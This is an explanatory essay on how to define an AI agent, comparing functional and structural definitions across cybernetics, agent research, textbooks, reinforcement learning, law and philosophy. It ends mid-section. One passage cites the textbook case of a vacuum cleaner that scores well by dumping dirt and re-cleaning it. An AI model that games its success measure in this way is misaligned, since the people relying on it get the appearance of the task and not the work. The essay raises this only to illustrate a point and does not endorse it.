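# How to define an AI agent: by what it does or by how it is built

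## The question and the systems a definition has to sort

In the loosest sense, an AI agent is an AI system that gives answers and also takes actions, such as editing a file, booking a table or sending a message, without a person directing each step. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) mentions an online directory that lists more than 600 products called agents. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), an earlier catalogue of such products, found no widely accepted definition of the term, and *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) still found none more than a year later.

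Two current definitions of an AI agent describe quite different things. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, told reporters at its developer conference in October 2025 that an AI agent is "a system that can do work independently on behalf of the user". The software developer Simon Willison, who collects definitions of the term, published the line from the press pack and complained that it was vague. LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, has a more technical definition. Its *What is an agent?* reserves the word for systems that use an LLM "to decide the control flow of an application". An LLM, or large language model, is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, and control flow is the order in which a program carries out its steps.

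Both companies seem to mean what they wrote. OpenAI used nearly the same wording in *New tools for building agents* (2025), seven months before the conference. Ou (2026) restated LangChain's formula in *What is an AI agent?* in July of that year, after four years of shipping agents by the company's count.

OpenAI's sentence describes what a system does, without mentioning a language model or any other part. LangChain's sentence describes one part and how it connects to the rest, and it leaves open whether the system gets anything done. A program that has a model sort email into two piles, then runs different code for each pile, satisfies LangChain's definition. Ou accepts this and puts such a "router" at the low end of a scale. In its original post, LangChain concedes that the definition is imperfect, since people tend to picture an agent as something advanced, autonomous and human-like.

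A functional definition, like OpenAI's, specifies what a system must do, or be able to do, to count as an agent. A structural definition, like LangChain's, specifies what parts the system must have and how they connect. Documents for policymakers often define agents by function. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as "systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes them as "systems that can act autonomously". Writers explaining how agents work use structural definitions. For example, the legal paper *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes a language model that draws on outside resources for planning, memory and tool use.

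In practice, the two kinds of definition mix. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* opens with a definition by function, but it soon rules out applications that contain a language model without using it to control the work, and then lists three components (a model, tools and instructions). Its first code sample is a "weather agent", which consists of a model, one sentence of instructions and one function that fetches the weather. The sample has all three components, but it is harder to say whether it works independently on anyone's behalf. LangChain's formula is mainly about how a system is built, but it includes the word "decide", which describes something the model does.

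Together, the two ideas describe an agent as a general-purpose model connected to planning scaffolding that autonomously pursues underspecified goals, meaning goals that come without a full account of how to reach them. Both ideas appear in Casper and colleagues. Pursuing such goals is among the properties they used to select systems, whereas the combination of model and scaffolding is how they say "contemporary" agents are "generally" built. Their description therefore allows for agents built in some other way, and for systems that have these parts but are not agents.

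### The vocabulary, on one worked case

Most of the terms come up when a programmer asks a coding tool to find out why a program crashes and fix it.

The tool has a model at its centre, but the word "model" is used inconsistently. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers, reviewed more than 80 regulatory and technical documents, and found usage so uneven that it proposed its own definitions. For neural networks, it defines a model as the architecture (the layout of the calculation) and the trained parameters (the numbers set by training). It defines a system as the model plus further components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. In the *International AI Safety Report*'s example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

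A general-purpose model is one that people can use for many tasks without retraining it. Today that usually means a large language model, though the category has no sharp boundary. The same report classifies AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose AI because people can adapt such models to a variety of tasks.

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and returns text that would plausibly come next (University of Illinois, *Reasoning, agents, and related LLM-using tools*). Nothing carries over from one call to the next unless other software puts it back into the prompt, which is why *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) calls the model a "stateless inference engine". On its own, the model in the coding tool cannot open the crashing program and has no record of having read it before.

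Scaffolding is the software around a model that calls it repeatedly and gives it prompts, memory, tools and planning aids. Many engineers call it a harness. It places the programmer's request in a prompt, together with a list of available tools. The model returns text in an agreed format that names a tool and gives its inputs, such as the file-reading tool and the name of a file. This is a tool call, a model's request that outside software do something. The software reads the file and adds the contents to the next prompt. The model may then request an edit, and after that a test run. In OpenAI's kit for developers, the loop ends when the model returns a response with no tool call, or calls a tool that the developer has reserved for the final output.

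The environment is whatever the system can observe or change. Here it is the files and the test results, and for a robot it would be a room.

In most software, the programmer fixes the control flow by writing every branch and the condition for taking it. In the crash example, nobody wrote down the sequence "read, edit, test". The model's outputs determined it one call at a time, which is all that LangChain's "decide" needs to mean. Ou separates three questions: who determines the output of each step, who determines which step comes next, and who determines which steps are available. A model may determine the output of every step without determining the order. Verbs such as "decide", "choose" and "pursue" are shorthand throughout this field, and Staufer and colleagues say in a footnote that they use them for computational processes, without attributing human-like intention to the software.

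A system's principal is the person or body it acts for. In the example it is the programmer, or perhaps the programmer's employer. OpenAI's definition assumes that a system has a principal, but LangChain's does not, so a program that served nobody could still meet it.

### Four forms a definition can take

A definition of an agent can go by function or by structure, and either kind can separate agents from everything else more or less strictly. People who argue about agents often disagree about how strict to be without noticing.

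The strictest form of definition gives necessary and sufficient conditions, so a system is an agent if it meets all of them and is not an agent if it fails any. LangChain's sentence, read literally, has this form with a single condition, that a language model's output determines the order of steps. Such a definition gives a clear answer whenever the facts are clear, but a single counterexample refutes it.

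Under a cluster definition, a system is an agent if it has enough of several listed features. Casper and colleagues used four properties from earlier research: the system can reach a goal without precise instructions (underspecification), it affects the world with little human mediation (directness of impact), it acts as if in pursuit of an objective (goal-directedness), and it can make plans and carry them out step by step (long-term planning). A system qualifies if it shows "to some significant degree, a combination" of these. This doesn't specify how many properties a system needs or how much of each, so classifying systems takes judgement. To decide, they excluded systems with no meaningfully higher degree of agency than ChatGPT-4o, a chatbot of the time that could search the web. They kept the discretion to include a few products that leading companies had announced but not yet released,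 and ended up with a list of 67 systems.

Many researchers now treat agency as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no property. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) defines it as the degree to which a system acts directly in the world towards distant goals, with little human intervention or specification of the method. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) lists factors that make a system "more agentic" instead of adding another definition. Some of these factors concern function, such as pursuing complex goals without instruction, and others concern structure, such as using tools or planning routines. Ou's scale covers only structure. Its six levels run from hand-written logic, where the model controls nothing, to a system that builds and remembers its own tools, and Ou compares them to the numbered levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted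 Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, combines a threshold with a scale, setting three minimum requirements (a measurable effect on the environment, goal-directed behaviour, and a lasting representation of the environment's state) and grading the systems that meet them on five dimensions.

Other definitions are working rules, adopted for one purpose and not defended as the truth about agents. Staufer and colleagues needed to choose products for their index, a successor to the one by Casper and colleagues. They defined "goal complexity" as the ability to make at least three tool calls autonomously and to accept a high-level task without step-by-step instructions, and "environmental interaction" as write access to a computer plus the ability to choose tools. The three-call threshold is not meant to mark where agency begins, but two people who apply these criteria to the same product will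 mostly agree. Such agreement was less assured under the looser wording of the earlier index.

A working rule also includes conditions unrelated to agency. To enter the index, a product had to be publicly available and significant, for instance by attracting at least 10,000 searches or coming from a developer worth at least a billion dollars. The index excludes GitHub Copilot because it is only for coding. The index kept 30 of 95 candidates, but exclusion doesn't mean the other 65 aren't agents.

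### Seven test systems

The easiest way to judge a definition is by which systems it includes and excludes. Each definition here is tested on the same seven systems, listed below. Three have no language model, and the four that do differ mainly in what the surrounding software lets the model's output control.

- A thermostat measures the temperature of a room and compares the reading with a number that someone has set. When the reading falls below that number it switches the heating on, and when the room is warm enough it switches the heating off.
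- AlphaGo, the program from the company DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used neural networks to propose promising moves and to estimate which side was winning. A search procedure explored possible continuations of the game with the help of those estimates, and the program played the move that the search favoured.
- A Waymo driverless car uses cameras, radar and laser sensors to locate the vehicles and people around it, and its software predicts how they will move. The passenger supplies a destination, and the software then plans a path, steers and brakes, with constant revision as the traffic changes.
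- A chatbot without tools wraps the user's words in some additional text, sends the result to a language model and displays the reply, sometimes after a further call to a model that checks the reply for harmful content. It can put text on a screen and do nothing else, so any further effect depends on what the reader does.
- A fixed workflow calls a model at set points in a sequence that a programmer wrote in advance. One might summarise every incoming complaint, call the model again to draft a reply, and store both for a clerk, in that order each time, whatever the complaint contains.
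- A coding agent such as Claude Code, made by the company Anthropic, runs in a programmer's terminal and connects a language model to tools that read files, edit them and execute code. It works by the loop in the crash example, with the result of each tool call going into the prompt for the next.
- An orchestrating model hands parts of a task to other model loops, known as subagents. In Anthropic's Research feature, which Willison describes, a lead model plans the inquiry and uses tool calls to start three to five subagents, each with a prompt and a working memory of its own, which search in parallel and return condensed findings for the lead model to assemble.

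Agents are harder to count in the case of the orchestrating model than in the others. Anthropic counts the lead model and each subagent separately, while a user who types one question and receives one report might reasonably count one. Boris Mann, in a remark that Willison collected in May 2026, called the phrase "11 AI agents" meaningless and compared it to having 11 spreadsheets or browser tabs open.

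## Earlier ideas of artificial agency, from cybernetics to reinforcement learning

By 1996, an IBM white paper had already expressed an idea similar to OpenAI's phrase "independently on behalf of the user". It defined intelligent agents as software that carries out operations for a user "with some degree of independence or autonomy". *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) quotes this definition and nine others from the period. One requires dialogue and negotiation, while another requires action in the real world, which Franklin and Graesser read as excluding software altogether. They suspected that each author had based the definition on the examples they had in mind. Earlier definitions fit the same pattern. Engineers, programmers and roboticists had been describing artificial agency since the 1940s, often under another name, and each group had a particular problem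 to solve.

### Purpose as the correction of error

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device for anti-aircraft gunners that would forecast where an enemy plane would be when the shell arrived. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the short essay *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) to this work. He considers the essay central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. In the essay, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow aimed to describe some machines as purposeful without supposing that a future goal causes present behaviour.

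In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow considered only an object's inputs, its outputs and the relation between them, and deliberately left out its internal organisation. That makes their definition functional, although they use the word "functional" for the opposite approach, the study of internal structure. They call behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in some definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. They admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague. They call purposeful behaviour teleological if it is controlled by negative feedback, so the remaining distance from the goal determines what the object does next.

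Rosenblueth and colleagues counted a target-seeking torpedo as purposeful. They did not count a clock, because its hands move regularly but not towards any final condition, or a gun, because it can be fired at random. A snake's strike at a frog falls in between, because it has a goal but is over too quickly for any signal from the frog to correct it. They applied the same analysis to breakdowns, comparing a machine that overcorrects and swings further and further past a moving target to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they carry a glass of water to the mouth.

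A thermostat fits, though the essay doesn't mention one, since the gap between the reading and the chosen temperature controls the heating. But under the classification, only objects that supply the energy of their own output can have a purpose. The switch on the wall controls energy that comes from elsewhere, so the thermostat has to be taken together with the boiler to qualify.

Of the other test systems, the Waymo car ranks highest, because it has to foresee its own path and those of everyone nearby. In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", a cat that runs to where the mouse is going to be makes a first-order prediction, and throwing a stone at a moving target takes a second-order one, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. The coding agent also qualifies, with failed tests as its error signal. The chatbot without tools is more like the snake, because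 no feedback from the goal corrects a reply while the model is producing it, though the user can complain and get another.

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby added adaptation with his homeostat, a machine of the late 1940s made of four connected units. When an electrical value in one unit left its safe range, that unit changed its own settings at random until the whole machine was stable again. Unlike a thermostat, which corrects a room's temperature by a fixed rule, the homeostat could change the rule it followed.

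### Messages, plans and reflexes

In 1973, Carl Hewitt, Peter Bishop and Richard Steiger wanted to describe an intelligent system as many parts that run at the same time, with no central program controlling them. They proposed the actor, a unit of computation that responds to a message by sending further messages, creating more actors, or changing how it will handle the next message. This idea is structural because an actor needs no goal.

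Hewitt's actor model fed into one common use of "agent" two decades later. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, describe that use as a self-contained process that has its own state and communicates by passing messages, and they see it as a natural development of this style of programming. A lead model and its subagents fit the description easily, but so would the fixed workflow if its programmer built it out of message-passing parts. Course slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) add a condition to exclude ordinary software components: an agent decides for itself whether to act on a request. Oddly, a chatbot that declines a harmful request meets this condition better than a workflow that drafts a reply to everything. Hewitt later remarked that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses agent researchers just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses AI researchers.

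Other researchers wanted to know how a machine could work out what to do. Symbolic planners represent the world in logical statements and look for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. Aristotle described an early form of this method, in which one starts from the goal, finds what would bring it about, then what would bring that about, until one reaches something one can do now. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the third edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, treats Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver as a program that implements this procedure.

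A planner of this kind can fail if the world changes while it is computing or carrying out its plan. In the 1990s, Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff developed belief-desire-intention designs, which store beliefs about the world, desires (states to bring about) and intentions (plans the program has committed to). Because it commits to a plan, the program doesn't have to reconsider everything at each step, but it can drop the plan if its beliefs change. Whether a program counts as this type of agent depends on its data structures. AlphaGo doesn't count because it holds no commitment from one move to the next. Coding agents that write a to-do list and keep it in the prompt come fairly close, though they use plain text instead of logic.

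Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, designed robots without a central plan. His subsumption architecture stacks layers of control, each of which connects sensing directly to action, and his robot Herbert wandered around offices collecting drink cans. Pattie Maes, who worked in the same spirit, defined autonomous agents in 1995 as computational systems that inhabit a "complex dynamic environment", sense and act in it autonomously, and thereby realise the goals or tasks for which they were designed. Her definition, which Franklin and Graesser quote, requires neither plans nor symbols, so it leaves open how an agent should work inside. Whether a system qualifies depends mostly on whether its environment is complex and dynamic. The Waymo car clearly qualifies. Whether a thermostat does depends on how complex one thinks a room is, and Franklin and Graesser weren't sure that the definition excluded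 even a payroll program.

### Telling an agent from a program

By the mid-1990s agents had become fashionable, and Wooldridge and Jennings cited a consultancy's forecast of a US$3.5 billion industry by 2000. Because people were using the word "agent" for mail sorters, robots and hypothetical air-traffic controllers that negotiate with each other, they separated two notions of agency.

The weak notion, which they thought fairly uncontroversial, has four properties:

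- autonomy: the system operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state;
- social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of agent-communication language;
- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes;
- pro-activeness: it doesn't only respond, but can take the initiative towards a goal.

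The strong notion adds that people either conceptualise or implement the system using concepts that usually apply to humans, such as belief, intention and obligation. A few researchers added emotions or an animated face. Implementing and conceptualising are very different conditions, because implementing a system with beliefs means building something into it, as Rao and Georgeff did, while conceptualising it that way only means describing it. Wooldridge and Jennings concede, following work that builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that more or less any object can be described this way.

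The weak notion excludes the thermostat, which doesn't communicate with anyone or take the initiative. The social ability requirement also excludes AlphaGo, unless a move on the board counts as a message. The chatbot has social ability, and its environment can be the user, since Wooldridge and Jennings allow for "a user via a graphical user interface". But it fails the initiative requirement because it waits for a prompt.

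Franklin and Graesser instead looked for the minimum that all agents share. Under their six-part definition, an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it. It does so over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, and in a way that affects what it will sense later. The last three parts exclude programs such as payroll software, which takes in data and prints cheques. The cheques don't normally change what the program reads next, and after each run it "goes into a coma" until someone calls it again. An ordinary spell checker fails for the same reasons, but one that corrects text as a person types might qualify. Whether something is an agent also depends on its environment, so a robot whose only sensors are cameras is not an agent in the dark.

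They accepted that a thermostat meets all six conditions. They placed it at the bottom of the range, with one or two senses, a single action and "an absurdly simple control structure", and wrote that any definition carries such risks at the extremes. They compared their approach to mathematics, where one first defines a very broad class of objects, then adds conditions to pick out the subclasses worth studying. They said their class was too large to be useful as it stood, so they offered further properties to narrow it, such as learning, communication and mobility, which allow more specific terms like "mobile, learning agent".

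That defence is reasonable but not quite consistent. Their table of properties defines "goal-oriented" as not simply acting in response to the environment, and they state that every agent by their definition is goal-oriented. But a thermostat simply responds to its environment. Either their definition of "goal-oriented" is too strong or they shouldn't have counted the thermostat as an agent.

Here is how three of the definitions sort the seven systems, if one applies them fairly literally:

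| System | Control by feedback (Rosenblueth and colleagues) | Weak notion (Wooldridge and Jennings) | Six-part definition (Franklin and Graesser) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermostat | Yes, with its boiler | No | Yes |
| AlphaGo | Arguably | No | Doubtful |
| Waymo car | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot without tools | No, within one reply | No | No |
| Fixed workflow | No | No | No |
| Coding agent | Yes | Yes | Yes, while a task runs |
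| Orchestrating model | Yes | Yes | Yes, while a task runs |

AlphaGo is a doubtful case in the last column because Franklin and Graesser say that an agent does not need anyone to feed it input or use its output. In the match against Lee Sedol, a person placed AlphaGo's stones on the board. The chatbot fails this requirement more clearly.

Their account can also be used to count the agents in the orchestrating system. They describe Sumpy, a program that looks after a file system and has four parts. One part moves through the directories, one compresses files, one backs them up, and one puts Sumpy to sleep when the machine is busy. Each part senses and acts for itself and has its own small agenda, so Sumpy is both one agent and a system of several. If only the lowest layer could sense and only the highest could act, the parts would probably not count as separate agents. Anthropic's research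 subagents each run their own searches and read the results, so on this view Anthropic is right to count several agents and the user is right to count one.

### The textbook definition, edition by edition

The best-known definition comes from Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence*. "Intelligent Agents", the second chapter of the first edition (1995), defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Russell and Norvig needed a common framework for a field that had split into search, logic, planning, vision and learning, and their preface to the second edition describes the intelligent agent as the book's main unifying theme.

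The definition excludes very little, but that hardly matters for that purpose. The first edition treats a clock as a "degenerate" agent that perceives nothing, and a calculator's square-root function as an agent that perceives keystrokes and acts by displaying a number. Franklin and Graesser pointed out that if input counts as sensing and output as acting, every program is an agent. All seven test systems would therefore be agents too. Russell and Norvig had already written that the notion is "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization". Another AI textbook, in its section *Agents*, includes even the wind and gravity, but distinguishes "purposive" agents, which have preferences.

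Russell and Norvig's book distinguishes agents by their rationality. For every possible percept sequence (everything the agent has perceived so far), a rational agent does whatever is expected to maximise its performance measure, given that evidence and its built-in knowledge. Outside observers set this standard of success, and the agent need not contain any representation of it. *Intelligent Agents*, the same chapter in the third edition, shows how the choice of measure affects what a rational agent does. If a vacuum cleaner's measure is the amount of dirt it picks up, a rational one could clean the floor, dump the dirt, and clean it again.

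This later version of the chapter also separates the agent function from the agent program. The function is a mapping from percept sequences to actions, which an outside observer could in principle write down as a table by watching the agent. The program is what runs inside. It could simply be the table, and Russell and Norvig agree that a table-driven agent would behave exactly as required, but the table would be far too large. If *P* is the set of possible percepts and the agent receives *T* of them in its lifetime, the table needs |*P*| + |*P*|² + … + |*P*|^*T* entries. For an hour of driving with one camera, that number has well over 200 billion digits. Russell and Norvig therefore define the agent by its behaviour and look inside it for an engineering reason, which is that something has to produce that behaviour in a reasonable amount of memory.

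When they turn to an agent's internals, they give the formula "agent = architecture + program". The architecture is the computing device with its sensors and effectors, and possibly software that shields the program from the raw machine. This is an early definition by structure, at least in form, but it works poorly as a test because an office computer running payroll software also has an architecture and a program. The formula helps a designer divide up the work, and nobody seems to have meant it to distinguish agents from other things.

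Later writers don't always credit the book accurately. Rickard (2023), in *Norvig's Agent Definition*, dates the version with "actuators" to 1995, but the book then said "effectors". "Actuators" is in the third edition, and LessWrong, a discussion site, cites the second edition of 2003 for it. The change of word hardly affects the definition, but two chapters of the same edition differ more. *Introduction* begins with a definition even looser than the famous one, that an agent is just something that acts. It then adds that people expect computer agents to do more, such as work autonomously, sense their surroundings, keep going for a long time, adapt to change, and form and pursue goals. A thermostat meets the famous definition but not these expectations, so an author can cite Russell and Norvig for a very permissive definition or for quite a demanding one.

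The word "autonomy" can also mislead. In the first edition, a system is autonomous to the extent that its own experience, rather than what the designer built in, determines its behaviour. The chapter's example of a lack of autonomy is a dung beetle that still goes through the motions of plugging its nest after someone has taken away its ball of dung. A footnote in the 1995 chapter mentions the other meaning, freedom from immediate human control, but says that the chapter uses the word in a stronger sense. A Waymo car that drove perfectly with nobody at the wheel, but learned nothing from its trips, would have a good deal of autonomy in the ordinary sense and much less in the chapter's.

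### The learner and its boundary

Reinforcement learning makes this kind of learning central. Researchers in the field study how a system can learn what to do from the consequences of its actions, without examples of the right answer. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (1998), define the agent as the learner and decision-maker, and the environment as everything outside it with which it interacts. At each step *t* the agent observes a state *S*ₜ and selects an action *A*ₜ. The environment returns a reward *R*ₜ₊₁, which is just a number, and a new state *S*ₜ₊₁. The agent's task is to learn to choose actions that maximise the expected value of the return,

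*G*ₜ = *R*ₜ₊₁ + γ*R*ₜ₊₂ + γ²*R*ₜ₊₃ + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

Sutton and Barto draw the boundary of the agent at the limit of its control. Anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment, including a robot's motors and sensors and an animal's muscles. The calculation of the reward is also part of the environment, even when it happens within the same body or computer as the agent. The boundary doesn't depend on what the agent knows, since an agent might know exactly how its reward is calculated.

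A thermostat is not an agent in this sense, because it has no reward and learns nothing. AlphaGo is harder to classify, because DeepMind trained it partly by reinforcement learning, over many games against versions of itself, but fixed its networks before it played Lee Sedol. During the match, it used what it had already learned. The coding agent's model also usually has fixed parameters while the agent looks for the cause of a crash.

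For the coding agent, this boundary is also far from current usage. If the model is the decision-maker, then the files, the tools and the software that calls the model are all part of the environment. People who describe an agent as a model plus scaffolding count that software as part of the agent. A reinforcement learning researcher and a software engineer could therefore agree on every fact about the same coding tool and disagree about which part is the agent.

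### Acting for a principal

In law and economics, an agent is someone who acts for someone else. Franklin and Graesser noted this sense, "one who acts in place of another with permission", and set it aside because anyone who acts for another must also act. That is true, but acting for someone also requires a relationship with that person, which sensing and acting alone don't create.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) defines agency in American law as the relationship that arises when one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees to do so. The agent can then bind the principal, for example by signing a contract. An estate agent who privately thinks the house is overpriced is still the seller's agent. The *Restatement* treats computer programs as instruments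 of the people who use them, so none of the seven test systems is an agent in this sense.

Economists dropped most of the legal conditions but kept delegation. Michael Jensen and William Meckling, in *Theory of the Firm* (1976), describe a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and delegates some decision-making authority to the agent. They expected the agent's interests to differ from the principal's, and they studied the costs of aligning them. They treated an agent's own goals as a problem to manage, whereas Franklin and Graesser count "its own agenda" as part of what makes something an agent. Wooldridge and Jennings mention an optional attribute called benevolence, which rules out the problem Jensen and Meckling studied by assuming that agents have no conflicting goals and always try to do what others ask of them.

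The two senses are easy to confuse in software because someone else usually sets the program's goals. Franklin and Graesser count goals that a designer built in as the agent's own. But a program can be an agent in one sense and not the other. Franklin and Graesser classify computer viruses as software agents, and a virus that has spread beyond its author's reach pursues an objective on nobody's behalf. A fixed workflow that issues refunds for a company serves a principal but pursues almost no goals of its own. IBM's definition required an agent to serve a user and to have some representation of the user's goals, while OpenAI's later definition mentions only the user.

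### Features that lasted and features that disappeared

Most of these definitions, from the feedback of 1943 to the reinforcement learning loop, connect sensing and acting in some way. Most also include a goal, or a measure of success in place of one, and some freedom from step-by-step control. Definitions from the 2020s have largely kept these features, though LangChain's requires only that the system control its own steps.

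Embodiment was the first requirement that definitions of an agent dropped. The definition that required action in the real world dates from 1991, but by 1995 Russell and Norvig were arguing that what matters is the complexity of the relationship between behaviour, percepts and goals, regardless of whether the environment is "real" or "artificial". Editing a file is now assumed to count as acting.

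Persistence lasted longer as a condition for agency. Researchers at Apple used it in 1994 to distinguish agents from subroutines, and Franklin and Graesser used it to exclude the payroll program. Today a coding agent may stop after one task, and a subagent may exist only for one search. Bent's requirement of a lasting representation of the environment is one of the few current conditions that resemble persistence. A system also no longer has to learn to count as an agent. Staufer and colleagues don't mention learning in the criteria for their index, and a system built on a model with fixed parameters can put notes in its prompt but doesn't otherwise change with experience.

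Social ability probably disappeared for a different reason. In 1995 it was a demanding condition, because programs needed a specially designed language to communicate with each other. Language models handle ordinary English, so nearly every product built on one meets the condition, including a chatbot without tools, and it no longer helps distinguish agents from the rest.

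## When a system can be said to have a goal

Most definitions of an agent mention a goal, but few explain what it takes for a system to have one. Casper and colleagues, for instance, call a system goal-directed if it acts as if in pursuit of an objective, which leaves open whether anything inside the system must correspond to that objective. Philosophers have argued about a version of this question for decades. Some identify goals by an agent's internal states, much as a structural definition identifies an agent by its parts, while others look only for patterns in what the agent does. Researchers, most of them at DeepMind, have since turned the behavioural view into quantitative tests.

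### Beliefs, desires and intentions

A person who turns on a light normally wants the room to be lit and believes that the switch will light it. In 1963 the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that such a desire and belief both explain the action and cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the view that grew out of his work the standard theory. On this theory, something is an intentional action if the agent's mental states cause it in the right way and make sense of it from the agent's point of view. The phrase "in the right way" excludes flukes. If a waiter wants to drop a tray, and the thought makes him so nervous that his hands shake and the tray falls, his desire caused the fall, but he didn't drop the tray intentionally.

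The theory also covers things people do by accident. Someone who turns on a light may alert a burglar without meaning to. Davidson still counts alerting the burglar as something the person did, because the same event was intentional under another description, "turning on the light". If a coding agent breaks one program while fixing another, the theory would count the breakage as its action only if what the agent did was intentional under some description.

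Davidson at first thought that an intention was just a suitable desire and belief, but he later changed his mind. Many philosophers now treat intentions as separate states that commit an agent to a plan and guide how the agent carries it out. The belief-desire-intention programs of the 1990s also represented intentions as separate states.

It is hard to say whether any software has beliefs and desires. Davidson argued in 1982 that having them requires competence in language, and that only humans therefore have them. At the time, this condition excluded machines about as firmly as it excluded dogs. Language models make it much less useful for excluding machines, although a system might be good with language and still lack beliefs.

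Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, treats acting for reasons as one of five dimensions on which to compare systems. A system can score zero on it and still be a simpler kind of agent. To score highly, a system needs beliefs, meaning informational states that can combine with different motives, represent things such as objects and properties, and change with new evidence. For example, a coding agent's record that a certain function returns nothing would have to be usable both for fixing a crash and for writing the manual, and it would have to change when a test contradicted it. The system should also be able to reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them. Dung considers these abilities together sufficient for intentional agency, but leaves open whether they are necessary.

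Some philosophers object that the standard theory is too restrictive. A spider crossing a table seems to be doing something, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Harry Frankfurt's spider as a case of goal-directed activity that falls short of intentional action. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) similarly calls the theory's dependence on mental states a significant shortcoming, given how much AI systems already behave like agents. A defender of the theory can reply that it describes one important kind of agency and leaves room for simpler kinds. That seems right, but then the theory provides no way to decide whether a thermostat or a coding agent has one of those simpler kinds.

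Other critics deny that reasons are the source of agency. They think an agent has a power to initiate action and can use it for no reason and without a prior intention. It isn't obvious what would count as this power in a program. A robot that picks its movements at random also starts them for no reason, but Dung says it is not an agent because it has no goal.

Frankfurt argued in 1971 that being a person requires having desires about one's own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want it, and whether the smoking is fully the smoker's own act depends partly on which desire the smoker identifies with. J. David Velleman concluded that the standard theory leaves the agent out, because a person can disown any ordinary desire that causes an action. Alfred Mele replied that the smoker does take part, though in a defective way, and that the theory was never meant to describe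 the best kind of human action. Mele's reply is convincing for software. Applying Frankfurt's condition to all agents would exclude most animals, and none of the definitions of an AI agent discussed so far comes close to requiring it.

### Goals as good predictions

Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. One can use physics (the physical stance), rely on what its designer built it to do (the design stance), or treat it as a rational agent and work out what it would do given its beliefs and desires (the intentional stance). On this view, a system has a goal if the intentional stance is a useful way to predict it, so one doesn't have to find beliefs and desires inside the machine.

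The intentional stance doesn't give everything a goal. If we suppose that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why its path curves, which Newton's laws already predict. Dung accepts Dennett's view for what he calls minimal goal-directedness, and gives a pocket calculator as an example of something that lacks it. The calculator gives right answers, but there is no state that it keeps seeking out or restoring, so attributing to it the goal of calculating correctly doesn't help predict what it will do. With a chess program, however, assuming that it is trying to capture the queen can help us predict a move that would take pages to derive from the code.

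Dung argues that the patterns are objective and that the intentional stance is only how we notice them. This responds to the worry that defining goals through the stance makes them depend on the observer's ignorance, since someone who could trace every step of the chess program would not need to attribute goals to it. A perfect physicist who predicted a coding agent one electron at a time would still miss that the agent keeps ending up with passing tests across many different bugs.

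Most defenders of the standard theory make a deeper objection, that a system has beliefs and desires only if the right states exist inside it, however well the stance predicts its behaviour. Russell and Norvig's impossibly large lookup table, for example, behaves exactly like a compact program that plans. The two have the same goals by Dennett's test, but a philosopher who requires representations of the goal inside the system would probably find them only in the program.

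The stance can also support more than one goal at a time. Dung writes that sufficiently complex language models are best predicted by assuming their goal is accurate text prediction. But when a coding agent is fixing a crash, assuming its goal is to make the test pass is surely a better way to predict its next tool call. Perhaps both descriptions are right at different levels of detail, but then there is no single answer to what the agent's goal is.

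Dung also describes a more demanding form of goal-directedness, in which the system represents how valuable each outcome is and which actions lead to it. A system that acts out of habit has only learned which actions tend to be rewarded. Psychologists tell the two apart by making an outcome less attractive and observing whether the behaviour changes. For instance, they might put an animal off the food it has learned to get by pressing a lever. An animal that presses to get the food then stops, but one that presses out of habit carries on.

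### Rewiring the heater

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is a rule that links what a system observes to what it does.

Their simplest example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. It can choose to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so with probability 0.25 it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. If the cheese is then moved so that it is on the left with probability 0.9, the two chances swap, and a mouse that is after cheese starts going left once it has learned of the change over repeated trials.

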